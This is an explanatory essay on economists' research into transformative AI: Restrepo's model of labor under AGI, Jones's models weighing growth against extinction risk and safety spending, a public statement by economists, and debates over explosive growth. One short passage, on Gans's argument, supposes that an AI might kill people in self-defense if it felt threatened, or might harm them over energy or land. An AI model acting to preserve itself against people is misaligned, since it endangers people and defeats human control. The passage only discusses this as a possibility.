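Korinek and Suh took their dates for general intelligence from a computer scientist. By the end of 2024, Korinek was urging other economists to take such dates seriously. In a summary of his research for the NBER, he reported that Geoffrey Hinton thought transformative AI possible before 2030. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected superintelligence "within a few thousand days," and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected transformative AI by 2027. Korinek accepted that such predictions were deeply uncertain but argued that the consequences would be large enough to study anyway.

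He had been studying them for nearly a decade, often with Joseph Stiglitz. In November 2024 he, Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal released a draft research agenda, the *ETAI White Paper* (2024), hoping to draw in others. Ten months later the three held an NBER conference on the subject at Stanford.

### A country of geniuses

Brynjolfsson opened the September 2025 conference by asking the authors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that the world had a "country of geniuses in a data center," as Agrawal and colleagues recount in their introduction to the volume. The phrase, from an essay by Amodei, means millions of AI systems that match or beat the brightest people in nearly every mental field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Each author had to work out what this would mean for one area of economics.

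The assignment let economists who doubted the technology work on it anyway, much as a climate economist can estimate the damage from four degrees of warming without predicting that much warming. According to Tom Cunningham, some participants still resisted the premise. Because of the format, none of the papers is evidence of whether or when such AI will arrive.

Agrawal read out parts of Daniel Kahneman's Toronto remarks, which the editors now called "remarkably prescient." They also put the papers online before the 2026 book. "There is some urgency to get things out," Korinek said, according to DT Next. Nordhaus had waited more than five years for a journal to publish his survey of the Singularity.

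### Sixteen chapters and nine challenges

Korinek and the other editors arranged the sixteen chapters in five parts and paired each chapter with a comment by another economist:

| Part | What its chapters ask | One of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | How does abundant intelligence change research, and could official statistics detect it? | Firms underuse AI "geniuses" at first, because they have organized their work to avoid the problems that only a genius can solve |
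| Markets and firms | Who captures the gains, and what happens when AI agents trade with each other? | Countries that import AI from a monopolist can lose jobs and purchasing power together |
| Labor and welfare | Who loses work, and what would people do instead? | 7.2 million American workers, mostly clerical, are highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt |
| Information | Does AI add to knowledge or wear it away? | If AI passes on information perfectly, people have less reason to produce any |
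| Policy and the long term | How would governments raise money, and what is safety worth? | Taxes could move from wages to consumption, and later to AI systems themselves |

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote the opening chapter, on "genius on demand." The NBER's ban on policy recommendations still applied, so the last part compares policies without endorsing any. Several contributors gave advice elsewhere. Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who wrote the chapter on taxes, argued in the Stanford lab's *Digitalist Papers* that governments should preserve their capacity to borrow and spend, according to McCourt's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*. Betsey Stevenson, Agrawal and Gans also wrote for both collections, which shows how small the new field still was.

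The editors' own agenda, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, sets out nine "Grand Challenges": growth, innovation, who gets the income, who makes the decisions, economic rivalry between nations, the flow of information, the safety of AI, human well-being and the transition itself. Korinek's summary of the draft in December 2024 listed only eight, leaving out the transition. The conference papers cover the nine unevenly, and no chapter is mainly about rivalry between nations.

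Safety risks are the most surprising item, because the danger that AI might kill everyone was not among the four themes of the 2019 volume. The two chapters furthest from the usual subjects of economics are about what people are worth to an economy that can do without them and how much to spend on keeping people alive.

### Work that growth can do without

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025), by then at Yale, extended the task model he had built with Acemoglu to AGI. He assumes that people have learned how to do every kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computation, which is how he defines AGI. He also assumes that the economy's computing power, or "compute," keeps growing without end.

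For each kind of work, let α be the compute that replaces one unit of human labor. If L people do the work and the economy also devotes compute Q to it, then

work done = L + Q/α.

Human work and compute are perfect substitutes in the model, with α units of compute replacing one unit of human work. When α is high, machines can do the job but need a lot of compute. Restrepo treats the "human touch" of a therapist this way, assuming that enough compute would make up for it.

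He then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics.

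Machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work. This seems to break David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, the idea that even a country that is worse at everything gains by specializing in what it does least badly. Suppose only people did one bottleneck task, such as repairing power lines. Machines would produce more and more of everything else while the number of repairs stayed fixed, so the price of a repair would rise until it was worth using compute for repairs. The price of supplementary work never rises that far.

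In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where A is the output from one unit of compute and H is the whole workforce, measured by the compute it would take to replace it. A worker's wage is A times the compute needed to replace that worker in the most computation-hungry job he or she can do.

With invented numbers, let one unit of compute replace one worker and produce $60,000 of output a year:

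| Compute per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | $120,000 | $60,000 | 50% |
| 9 units | $600,000 | $60,000 | 10% |
| 99 units | $6,000,000 | $60,000 | 1% |

The wage stays above zero because compute always has another use: when a person does a job, the machine that would have done it can earn $60,000 elsewhere. But the wage can't rise above that amount, so labor's share of income tends to zero as machines multiply. In today's economy, adding machines makes the next worker more valuable, but Restrepo's equation removes that effect.

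People in supplementary jobs fare no better. They keep their jobs because they earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, but their pay doesn't rise. In April, Fortune (2026) reported the paper as an argument that most human work won't be automated. Restrepo more tentatively called it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers can perform 10^21, which makes them equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. That would take 16 years or more if it doubled every year, and labor could still receive half of all income at that point. The comparison is rough, since software may need far more or far less computation than a brain does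 for the same job. But it suggests that labor's share of income would take a long time to vanish, and that other things will determine what workers earn until then.

### What workers gain, and whether growth explodes

Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn more than before AGI. A small cross-section of workers could separate from the rest of the economy, keep producing in the old way, and earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, this rearrangement cannot raise total output, so the same workers must produce and earn at least as much if they don't separate. The proof concerns total wages, and people with scarce skills can still lose a great deal. It also fails if production needs land or energy, because the separate group would have to compete with the machines for them. Korinek and Stiglitz had reached their harsher result for workers partly by assuming that such a resource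 is scarce.

The discussants, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), called the gain to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*. Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, whereas workers will start from today's economy, where machines already do part of the work. When machines take over the most expert part of someone's job, that person's wage tends to fall. The discussants added that the owners of AI might gain enough political power that firms would no longer pay workers what they contribute. Restrepo's results partly support them. Total wages rise smoothly throughout the transition if a shortage of compute holds automation back, but they can drop suddenly if compute is plentiful and each software breakthrough spreads at once. In that second case, each group of workers loses its remaining scarcity value as soon as its last task is automated.

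Thompson and colleagues also objected that Restrepo assumed compute would keep growing. Yearly gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Specialized AI chips kept improving for longer, but the group expects them to reach the same limits. Software has made up for the slowdown so far. They estimate that better algorithms helped language models as much between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

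The assumption matters for growth as well. When Restrepo lets machines do science, he finds that

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β),

where β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If compute grows by 20 percent a year and β is 2, output grows by 30 percent. He concludes that AGI needn't bring a growth explosion, since growth stays steady as long as compute grows steadily. But suppose that people spent a fixed share of output on new computers at a constant price. Compute would then grow faster the more of it there was, and the same equations would give infinite output in finite time, the Type II explosion of Aghion and colleagues. Restrepo rules that out by assumption.

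### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones of Stanford, who wrote the 2017 paper on AI and growth with Aghion and Benjamin Jones, began weighing growth against the risk of human extinction two years before the conference. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how long society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. A journal published the paper in 2024.

Suppose the AI raises consumption by g each year and brings a yearly risk δ of human extinction. After T years, expected welfare is

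e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT)),

where e^(−δT) is the chance that humanity has survived and u is the benefit people get from their consumption. One more year adds g to consumption and puts everything at risk with probability δ. Society should therefore stop when

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6.

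If growth is 10 percent a year and the risk is 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10, and the AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, while at 2 or more, there is a limit to how much well-being consumption can provide.

| γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
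|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones described his risk figures as "completely made up." He used them to show how sensitive the answer is to two numbers that nobody knows well.

A richer version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. With γ = 2, society should accept at most a 4.9 percent chance of extinction in return for 10 percent growth. Even immediate infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1 percent, because of the ceiling on utility. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent. Longer life and extinction are "in the same units," as Jones put it, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra goods do.

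The model can produce results that few people would accept. When Jones let AI halve the death rate and gave the distant future nearly as much weight as the present, even a 90 percent chance of extinction became worth taking. In the model, a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies is also no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. Jones acknowledged that many people feel the first is worse, and that their view could justify more caution.

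### Sixteen percent of GDP

By 2025 the question of whether to switch the AI on looked less practical. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that companies will build it and asked how much society should spend to make it safer. He compared AI with Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3 percent of those at risk and which the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to fight. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per capita.

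In the model people choose how much income to give up for ten years. Spending lowers the risk, with diminishing returns, and part of the risk is beyond anyone's power to remove. The best share of GDP to spend is roughly

φ × δ₀ × V − 1/(ξ × T).

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, and φ is the fraction of it that spending could remove. V is the value of people's remaining life, in years of income. ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years available. With a risk of 1 percent, φ and ξ at one half, V at 120 and T at ten, the formula gives 0.6 − 0.2, or 40 percent of GDP. The approximation is inaccurate for amounts this large, and the exact answer is 15.8 percent a year.

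| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then drew ten million combinations of inputs at random, with the risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the draws. For the United States, 1 percent would be almost $300 billion a year. The result doesn't depend on AI raising incomes quickly, which matters because Jones, in work with Christopher Tonetti, expects weak links to hold growth back.

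But in a third of the draws, the best amount was zero. With the other inputs at their baseline, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about a quarter of 1 percent, so people who believe the risk is one in a thousand can accept the argument and still favor spending nothing. The range of risks Jones chose is low by the standards of AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent in a large survey. The weaker input is ξ, because economists have estimates of the value of a life, but nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes.

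Judith Chevalier of Yale, the discussant, called the core of the argument "incontrovertible" but doubted that governments would act on it. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) compared AI with asteroids, which can also kill everyone. She estimated that the United States has spent some $3 billion to lower the ten-year risk of an asteroid wiping out its population by 0.0012 percentage points. That implies a value of about $750,000 a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she took as Jones's benchmark. Spending may be low because people don't grasp very small risks and because each country gains when others pay. Free riding could be worse with AI, because a country that skips the safety measures may also gain a commercial advantage. Her figures don't establish whether governments are wrong to spend at this level, and in a 2023 poll only 9 percent of Americans said NASA shouldn't bother with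 asteroids.

Joshua Gans, who attended the conference, reported that participants disagreed over the premise itself. Those from Silicon Valley were the most likely to think that superintelligent AI might well kill everybody. Gans argued against them in *I think we will be ok*. He reasoned that people aren't slowing AI down because it is so valuable, so they have no reason to threaten it, and an AI that nobody threatens has no reason to kill them in self-defense. This argument addresses only one version of the danger. A developer may want to replace one valuable system with a better one, and an AI might harm people over energy or land without feeling threatened. The dangers Jones considered also included criminals using AI to design a virus, and Gans himself wanted more attention paid to malicious users.

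### Four sentences

On July 13, 2026, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham released the statement *We Must Act Now*, signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signers ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, also signed, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*.

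According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab statement, AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as mass job loss and opportunities such as much higher living standards. The statement therefore calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics of this change and build institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society."

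The words "may" and "could" make the statement easy to sign, because an economist who puts the chance of such a transformation at 5 percent and one who puts it at 90 percent can both agree with all of it. It gives no growth rate or probability and doesn't call for a slowdown, and its "guardrails" could be anything from a tax to a rule about who pays for accidents. UVA Darden (2026), the business school where Korinek teaches, described the statement as one contribution to an "unsettled debate." A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had surveyed 16 leading economists. Half expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains, Platformer reported.

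Acemoglu was the most telling signatory, since he had estimated that AI would add less than 1 percent to total factor productivity over ten years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that he signed to support the "urgent need to redirect AI" so that it benefits workers. He and Simon Johnson had made that case in *Power and Progress* three years earlier, and the statement's last sentence comes close to it. He could sign without changing his forecast, because someone who expects small gains can still think that a large and badly directed change is possible. He did not mention growth in his comment. Calling for AI to be redirected also implies that the industry is now heading the wrong way. KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) noted that executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed too, and they are unlikely to say that of their own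 companies.

The signers therefore agreed on urgency but disagreed about what is coming. The call for AI that complements people is also hard to reconcile with some of the research behind it. In the long run Restrepo describes, more compute no longer makes an additional worker more productive, so AI can no longer be steered toward complementing workers. Steering makes sense in the years before that, or for anyone who thinks that long run will never come.

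### Why economists changed the subject

Better models brought in most of the newcomers. Agrawal and colleagues credit general-purpose language models and AI agents with changing the question from whether AI would affect the economy to how to manage a transformation. The economists who told The New York Times in April 2026 that they had changed their minds gave similar reasons. The organizers were convinced earlier. Korinek had been writing about labor-replacing machines since at least 2018, and a draft of the agenda existed before most of the agents did.

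Forecasts by company leaders gave the newcomers a deadline. The editors cite these forecasts in the first paragraph of their introduction, and the conference took its description of future AI from the head of a company trying to build it. Company leaders know more than economists about what the next model can do, but they also use their forecasts to raise money.

Funding explains less of the shift. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which now funds the NBER's work on AI together with Microsoft, had already supported the 2017 conference on narrow systems. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, so its funding raises a question about independence, but it doesn't explain why economists turned to general intelligence in 2025.

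Some economists in this research program have also worked for or advised AI companies. By July 2026 Korinek was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic. Restrepo disclosed in his chapter that he had sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. Aaron Chatterji, who co-wrote the chapter on firms, was OpenAI's chief economist. These companies benefit when respected scholars describe their product as the most important in history. They also hold data that scholars can't get elsewhere, such as the records of Claude use that part of the research on young workers relied on.

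There is little sign that the affiliations shaped the results. Korinek reached his main conclusions years before he joined Anthropic. Several chapters are unwelcome to the industry, including the one on monopoly by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton. Jones ended his paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. The premise is more open to influence than the reasoning, because any economist can check Restrepo's algebra or rerun Jones's simulation with other numbers. Economists still depend largely on AI companies for the date when machines will be able to do all human work.

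## If AI becomes very capable, why do many economists still expect modest growth?

By 2026 many economists accepted that AI might soon do much mental work better than people, yet most still expected the economy to grow at close to its usual pace. Their reasoning relies heavily on the weak links in Aghion, Jones and Jones's 2017 model, which are essential tasks that are hard to improve and so limit growth.

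Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, writing software and building houses, and half the workers do each. Call the output of the two tasks X₁ and X₂, and let both start at 1. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, total output is

Y = 1 / (½ × 1/X₁ + ½ × 1/X₂),

which also starts at 1. Now let AI write unlimited software. The term with X₁ falls to zero, and total output rises to 2. With an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes

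Y = (½ × √X₁ + ½ × √X₂)²,

and unlimited software gives unlimited output.

| Software output | Total output, elasticity ½ | Total output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

At the lower elasticity, the first tenfold improvement brings most of the gain. After that, people have more software than they can use but the same number of houses. If the programmers retrain as builders, the number of houses doubles and total output reaches 4, but output then stops growing until someone finds a faster way to build. At the higher elasticity, people are willing to take more software in place of houses.

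### Seventy years of automation, projected forward

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much weak links have held back the American economy since 1950, then used the same model to project forward. The figures here come from the March 2026 version of the paper, which is a preliminary draft.

In their model, either people or machines can do any task, and each improves at its own rate. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so tasks substitute for one another even less than software and houses do in the example above. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine costs no more than the worker. The firm gains nothing at first, because the two costs are equal, but it gains over time because machines improve faster than people. If a machine improves 3.6 percent a year faster than clerks do, it will do their work at half the cost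 20 years after the switch.

To apply this to history, Jones and Tonetti needed data on which tasks firms had automated and when, but none existed. In what they called their "heroic measurement," they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculated that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, 87 percent of TFP growth since then would not have happened.

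The 87 percent figure is sensitive to the elasticity used. It falls to 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises above 100 percent with 0.5, which makes sense only if other sources of productivity were shrinking. The results depend even more on the labels from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

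Jones and Tonetti then asked what would happen if AI became infinitely good at part of the economy. If that part accounts for a share s of spending and the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. Mental work accounts for an estimated third of GDP. Unlimited mental work would raise output by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 and by half at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75. These figures are for a case in which the replaced workers stay idle. If the workers moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the gain at 0.3 would be closer to 50 percent.

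The full simulation also covers research. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti ran it twice, at the pace of automation in all private business and at the faster pace of the computer industry:

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
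|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Above 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| GDP per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

They also simulated two possible long-run outcomes. In one, machines eventually do every task. In the other, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, and growth eventually falls to about half a percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. They chose that rate by introspection. In the private business version, the two outcomes look the same for the next 75 years. The computer version describes a break with the past that had not yet happened in late 2026, since output per hour was growing at about half that simulation's starting rate.

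Whether growth explodes depends on Φ, the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas. Growth explodes if Φ is above one, but if Φ is below one, growth settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the population growth rate. Φ is 2.06 in the computer version and 0.95 in the private business version. A value of 0.95 implies eventual growth of 19 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent, although the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly. At 0.90, the eventual rate would be 9 percent. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates therefore put the economy close to the dividing line, where a small error in Φ in either direction greatly changes growth in the distant future but has very little effect over the next few decades.

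### Is past automation a good guide?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepted the historical part of Jones and Tonetti's work but doubted that much about AI could be learned from it. A growth economist would have recognized every part of their model ten years earlier, and they calibrated it on decades when no machine could do research. One parameter describes how much harder each new idea is to find than the last, and Coey thought AI might change it by helping scientists find and recombine earlier work.

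Jones and Tonetti set the parameter φ, which is negative when past discoveries make new ones harder, at −2. If AI raised φ to −1, Φ in the private business version would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and slow growth would eventually become explosive. This would still take decades, since the explosion takes about 40 years even when Φ is 2.06.

Coey also objected that new ideas in the model improve every task in the same general way, whereas real inventors aim at bottlenecks because those are the most profitable problems to solve. If a shortage of houses holds back the economy, a robot that builds houses would be the most valuable invention. This is probably Coey's best point. Coey's suggestion to add "digital workers", whose numbers grow with investment, is weaker. Machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they do cheaply enough, so digital workers would matter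 only if they could do tasks that other machines could not. Coey conceded that "it takes a model to beat a model" and did not build one.

Others expected automation to come sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, predicted growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario Jones presented.

Jones defends the expectation of modest growth by pointing to the history of computing. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he wrote that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive. American growth stayed at about 2 percent a year. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explained that computers can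 invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. This accounts for the past well, but it is less convincing when applied to AI that can also choose the matrix, which is the kind of AI under debate.

Jones is hard to dismiss as an industry outsider. He has been a paid employee of Anthropic since June 30, 2026, while on leave from Stanford, though he finished the essay before the company approached him, according to the author's note in 冷眸's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of the essay.

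### What double-digit growth would require

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas credited AI with greater abilities than most skeptics did. Moll is a macroeconomist at the London School of Economics, and Imas is the Chicago economist who had begun to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution in late 2024. They believed AI's abilities were already exploding, and linked to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. They still thought growth above 10 percent a year was "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years. They considered 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, but said this was not a forecast.

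That baseline is modest only compared with the figures from AI companies. Moll and Imas advised people to ask first how rich they expect to be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. At that higher rate, people would be a hundred times as rich in 30 years. US output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, so even 4 to 5 percent would be a historic change.

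They agreed that standard theory allows explosive growth, and said a slightly modified undergraduate model can produce it. But they thought it would happen in practice only if five conditions all held.

**Rapid growth requires automation that is fast and reaches the whole economy.** The best counterargument comes from Epoch AI's simulations, in which growth can pass 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated. A few years of such growth would prove Moll and Imas wrong, but the simulations assume far more investment in AI than anyone has made.

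For AI to produce rapid growth, people have to keep spending heavily on what machines make. Moll and Imas suggested that spending might shift instead to messy jobs that resist automation, services in which customers want a human being, and scarce physical inputs. This matters because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of total spending. If automated goods are 40 percent of spending and their output grows by 25 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent, the economy grows by 10.6 percent. If automated goods become so cheap that they fall to 15 percent of spending, growth drops to 4.6 percent, even though their output still grows by 25 percent a year.

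The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle also complained in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that nearly all studies of AI examine how much more the economy could produce, and few examine what people would want the extra output for.

One answer to the worry about physical inputs comes from *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast episode by the research group Forethought. The guest used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could copy itself if labor were free. By this estimate, it could double about once a year, and raw materials were not a hard barrier. Such an economy grows by building factories, so at first it doesn't need consumers to want more of the same goods. But free labor is a large assumption, because it takes the first condition as met and assumes away the problem of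 messy jobs.

**Growth requires people to buy the output and firms to invest in producing it.** Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, traced the old fear that demand will fall short to the writers Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford, who argued that an economy of mass production must decline once most people lose the wages they used to spend on its products. Economists reply that the income workers lose goes to the owners of machines, who can spend it or invest it in more machines, and that governments can tax some of it and give it to everyone else. Demand would fall short only if the owners hoarded the money and governments did nothing. That could happen for a few years, as in a deep recession, but it is a poor reason to rule out fast growth for 15 years.

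**Rapid growth requires that AI not cause cyber incidents that destroy much of the economy's value.** Jones pointed out that weak links make such damage worse, because breaking one essential part of a chain can stop all of it. He gave the example of someone using a superhuman AI programmer to hack the financial system. The natural reply is that defenders will have the same tools, and that a single attack lowers the level of output without lowering its growth for long. An economy that grows by 20 percent and loses 5 percent of its output to an attack is still 14 percent larger at the end of the year. Only repeated attacks, or the fear of them, would hold growth down for a decade.

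**AI has to speed up technology by automating research.** The evidence favors the skeptics more on this point than on most of the others. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to sustain steady growth. Those who expect faster growth reply that AI could multiply the effort far more quickly. Under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, doubling research effort every year would eventually make the stock of ideas grow by about 26 percent a year, compared with the 1 percent they assume for 2020. The whole effort would have to double, including laboratories and clinical trials.

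Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* also sets out a general argument for increasing returns. Twice as many workers and machines can produce twice as many goods, and they also produce more ideas, which everyone can use at once, so output more than doubles. Human populations grow slowly, but a factory could build AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), both then at Epoch AI, relied partly on this argument. They examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found that none decisively ruled it out. Moll and Imas could agree with that finding, because an outcome with a few percent chance can be both "extremely unlikely" and "not ruled out". The dispute is over how likely explosive growth is.

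This argument depends largely on requiring all five conditions to hold. If each had an independent 70 percent chance, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. But the chances are not independent, because an AI good enough to automate research would also help firms install AI and defend their computers. It is also doubtful that all five are necessary. In the kind of economy Korinek and Suh modeled, where machines can eventually do all work and build more machines, reinvestment alone can bring double-digit growth.

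### The bet

Moll had offered to bet on the question in August. Under the terms recorded in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the side expecting fast growth wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population includes only human beings, even if official statistics someday count AI systems.

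The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each against $200,000 from Andrew Ho. Imas is not a party to the bet. At four-to-one odds, both sides break even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Moll's bet therefore shows that he thinks the chance is below 20 percent, but not how far below, and MacAskill could take the bet while thinking he would probably lose.

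Fifteen percent is also a higher threshold than the one in the essay. If the economy grew by 12 percent a year from 2028 on, Moll and Imas would have been badly wrong, but Moll would still collect $10,000. The bet also favors the skeptics because an extra $100,000 may be worth less to the winner than it is today if incomes rise by 15 percent a year. People who expect such growth therefore have less reason to bet on it. MacAskill's winnings, if any, will go to a charity that works on AI risks.

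### What 69 economists expected

Karger and colleagues surveyed a much broader group than the few people whose opinions set the odds in a bet. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with outstanding records, and 401 members of the public. The researchers described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030 and asked respondents which would be closest to what happened.

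The economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. In the moderate scenario, AI can finish programming jobs that would take a person five days and can run a partly independent research laboratory. In the rapid one, it beats every human software engineer and manages companies as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The economists were no more skeptical about the technology than the AI experts, who put the combined chance of moderate or rapid progress at 62 percent, compared with the economists' 61 percent.

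Given their own mix of expectations, the economists' median forecast for growth was 2.5 percent a year. Under rapid progress it was 3.5 percent, a pace the United States last sustained for a decade from 1992 to 2001. The difference would make the economy about 25 percent larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. That is a smaller gain than perfecting one task brings in the two-task economy. The economists still expected large effects on people. Under rapid progress, they expected the labor force to shrink to 59.1 percent of adults by 2030 and 55 percent in 2050, and attributed about half of the decline to AI. They expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 percent of the country's wealth in 2050, a share they last held in 1939.

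Their written explanations resemble Moll and Imas's list. They wrote that new technologies had taken decades to raise productivity and that human labor would remain a bottleneck in some industries. They also pointed to the years it takes to build power plants and data centers, the aging population, and the possibility that trade wars and political instability could offset some of the gain. Several noted that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth.

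Economists may also be anchoring, which means starting from a familiar number and adjusting it too little. American economists are used to growth of about 2 percent a year, and adding one and a half points looks like a small adjustment for a scenario with robot factories and AI chief executives. Delay could explain a low forecast for 2030, but the economists expected growth to be no faster by 2050, 20 years after the machines in the scenario arrive.

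But anchoring doesn't explain everything. The economists were willing to change their forecasts a lot for wealth and work, and they were very uncertain about growth, with 80 percent ranges for 2050 that ran from 1 to 7 percent. People without the anchor may not forecast any better. Moll and Imas suspected that people who predict double-digit growth would give much lower numbers if asked how rich they expect to be. Typical members of the public fall between the two groups. In a survey of American adults by Korinek and colleagues, the median answers matched the survey's scenario of substantial change, in which AI raises GDP by 8 percent by 2030.

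The wording of the scenarios may matter as much as anchoring. They describe what AI can do but give much less detail on what it costs or who uses it. Robots that "exist" might number a thousand or a billion. An economist could consistently forecast 3.5 percent growth after imagining a few expensive prototypes, or after assuming that law and custom would keep AI executives out of most boardrooms. Others may have pictured an economy that machines already run. Part of the disagreement in the survey could therefore reflect different readings of the question. Stating the hourly price of robot labor and the number of robots in use would have separated views about the technology from views about its effects.

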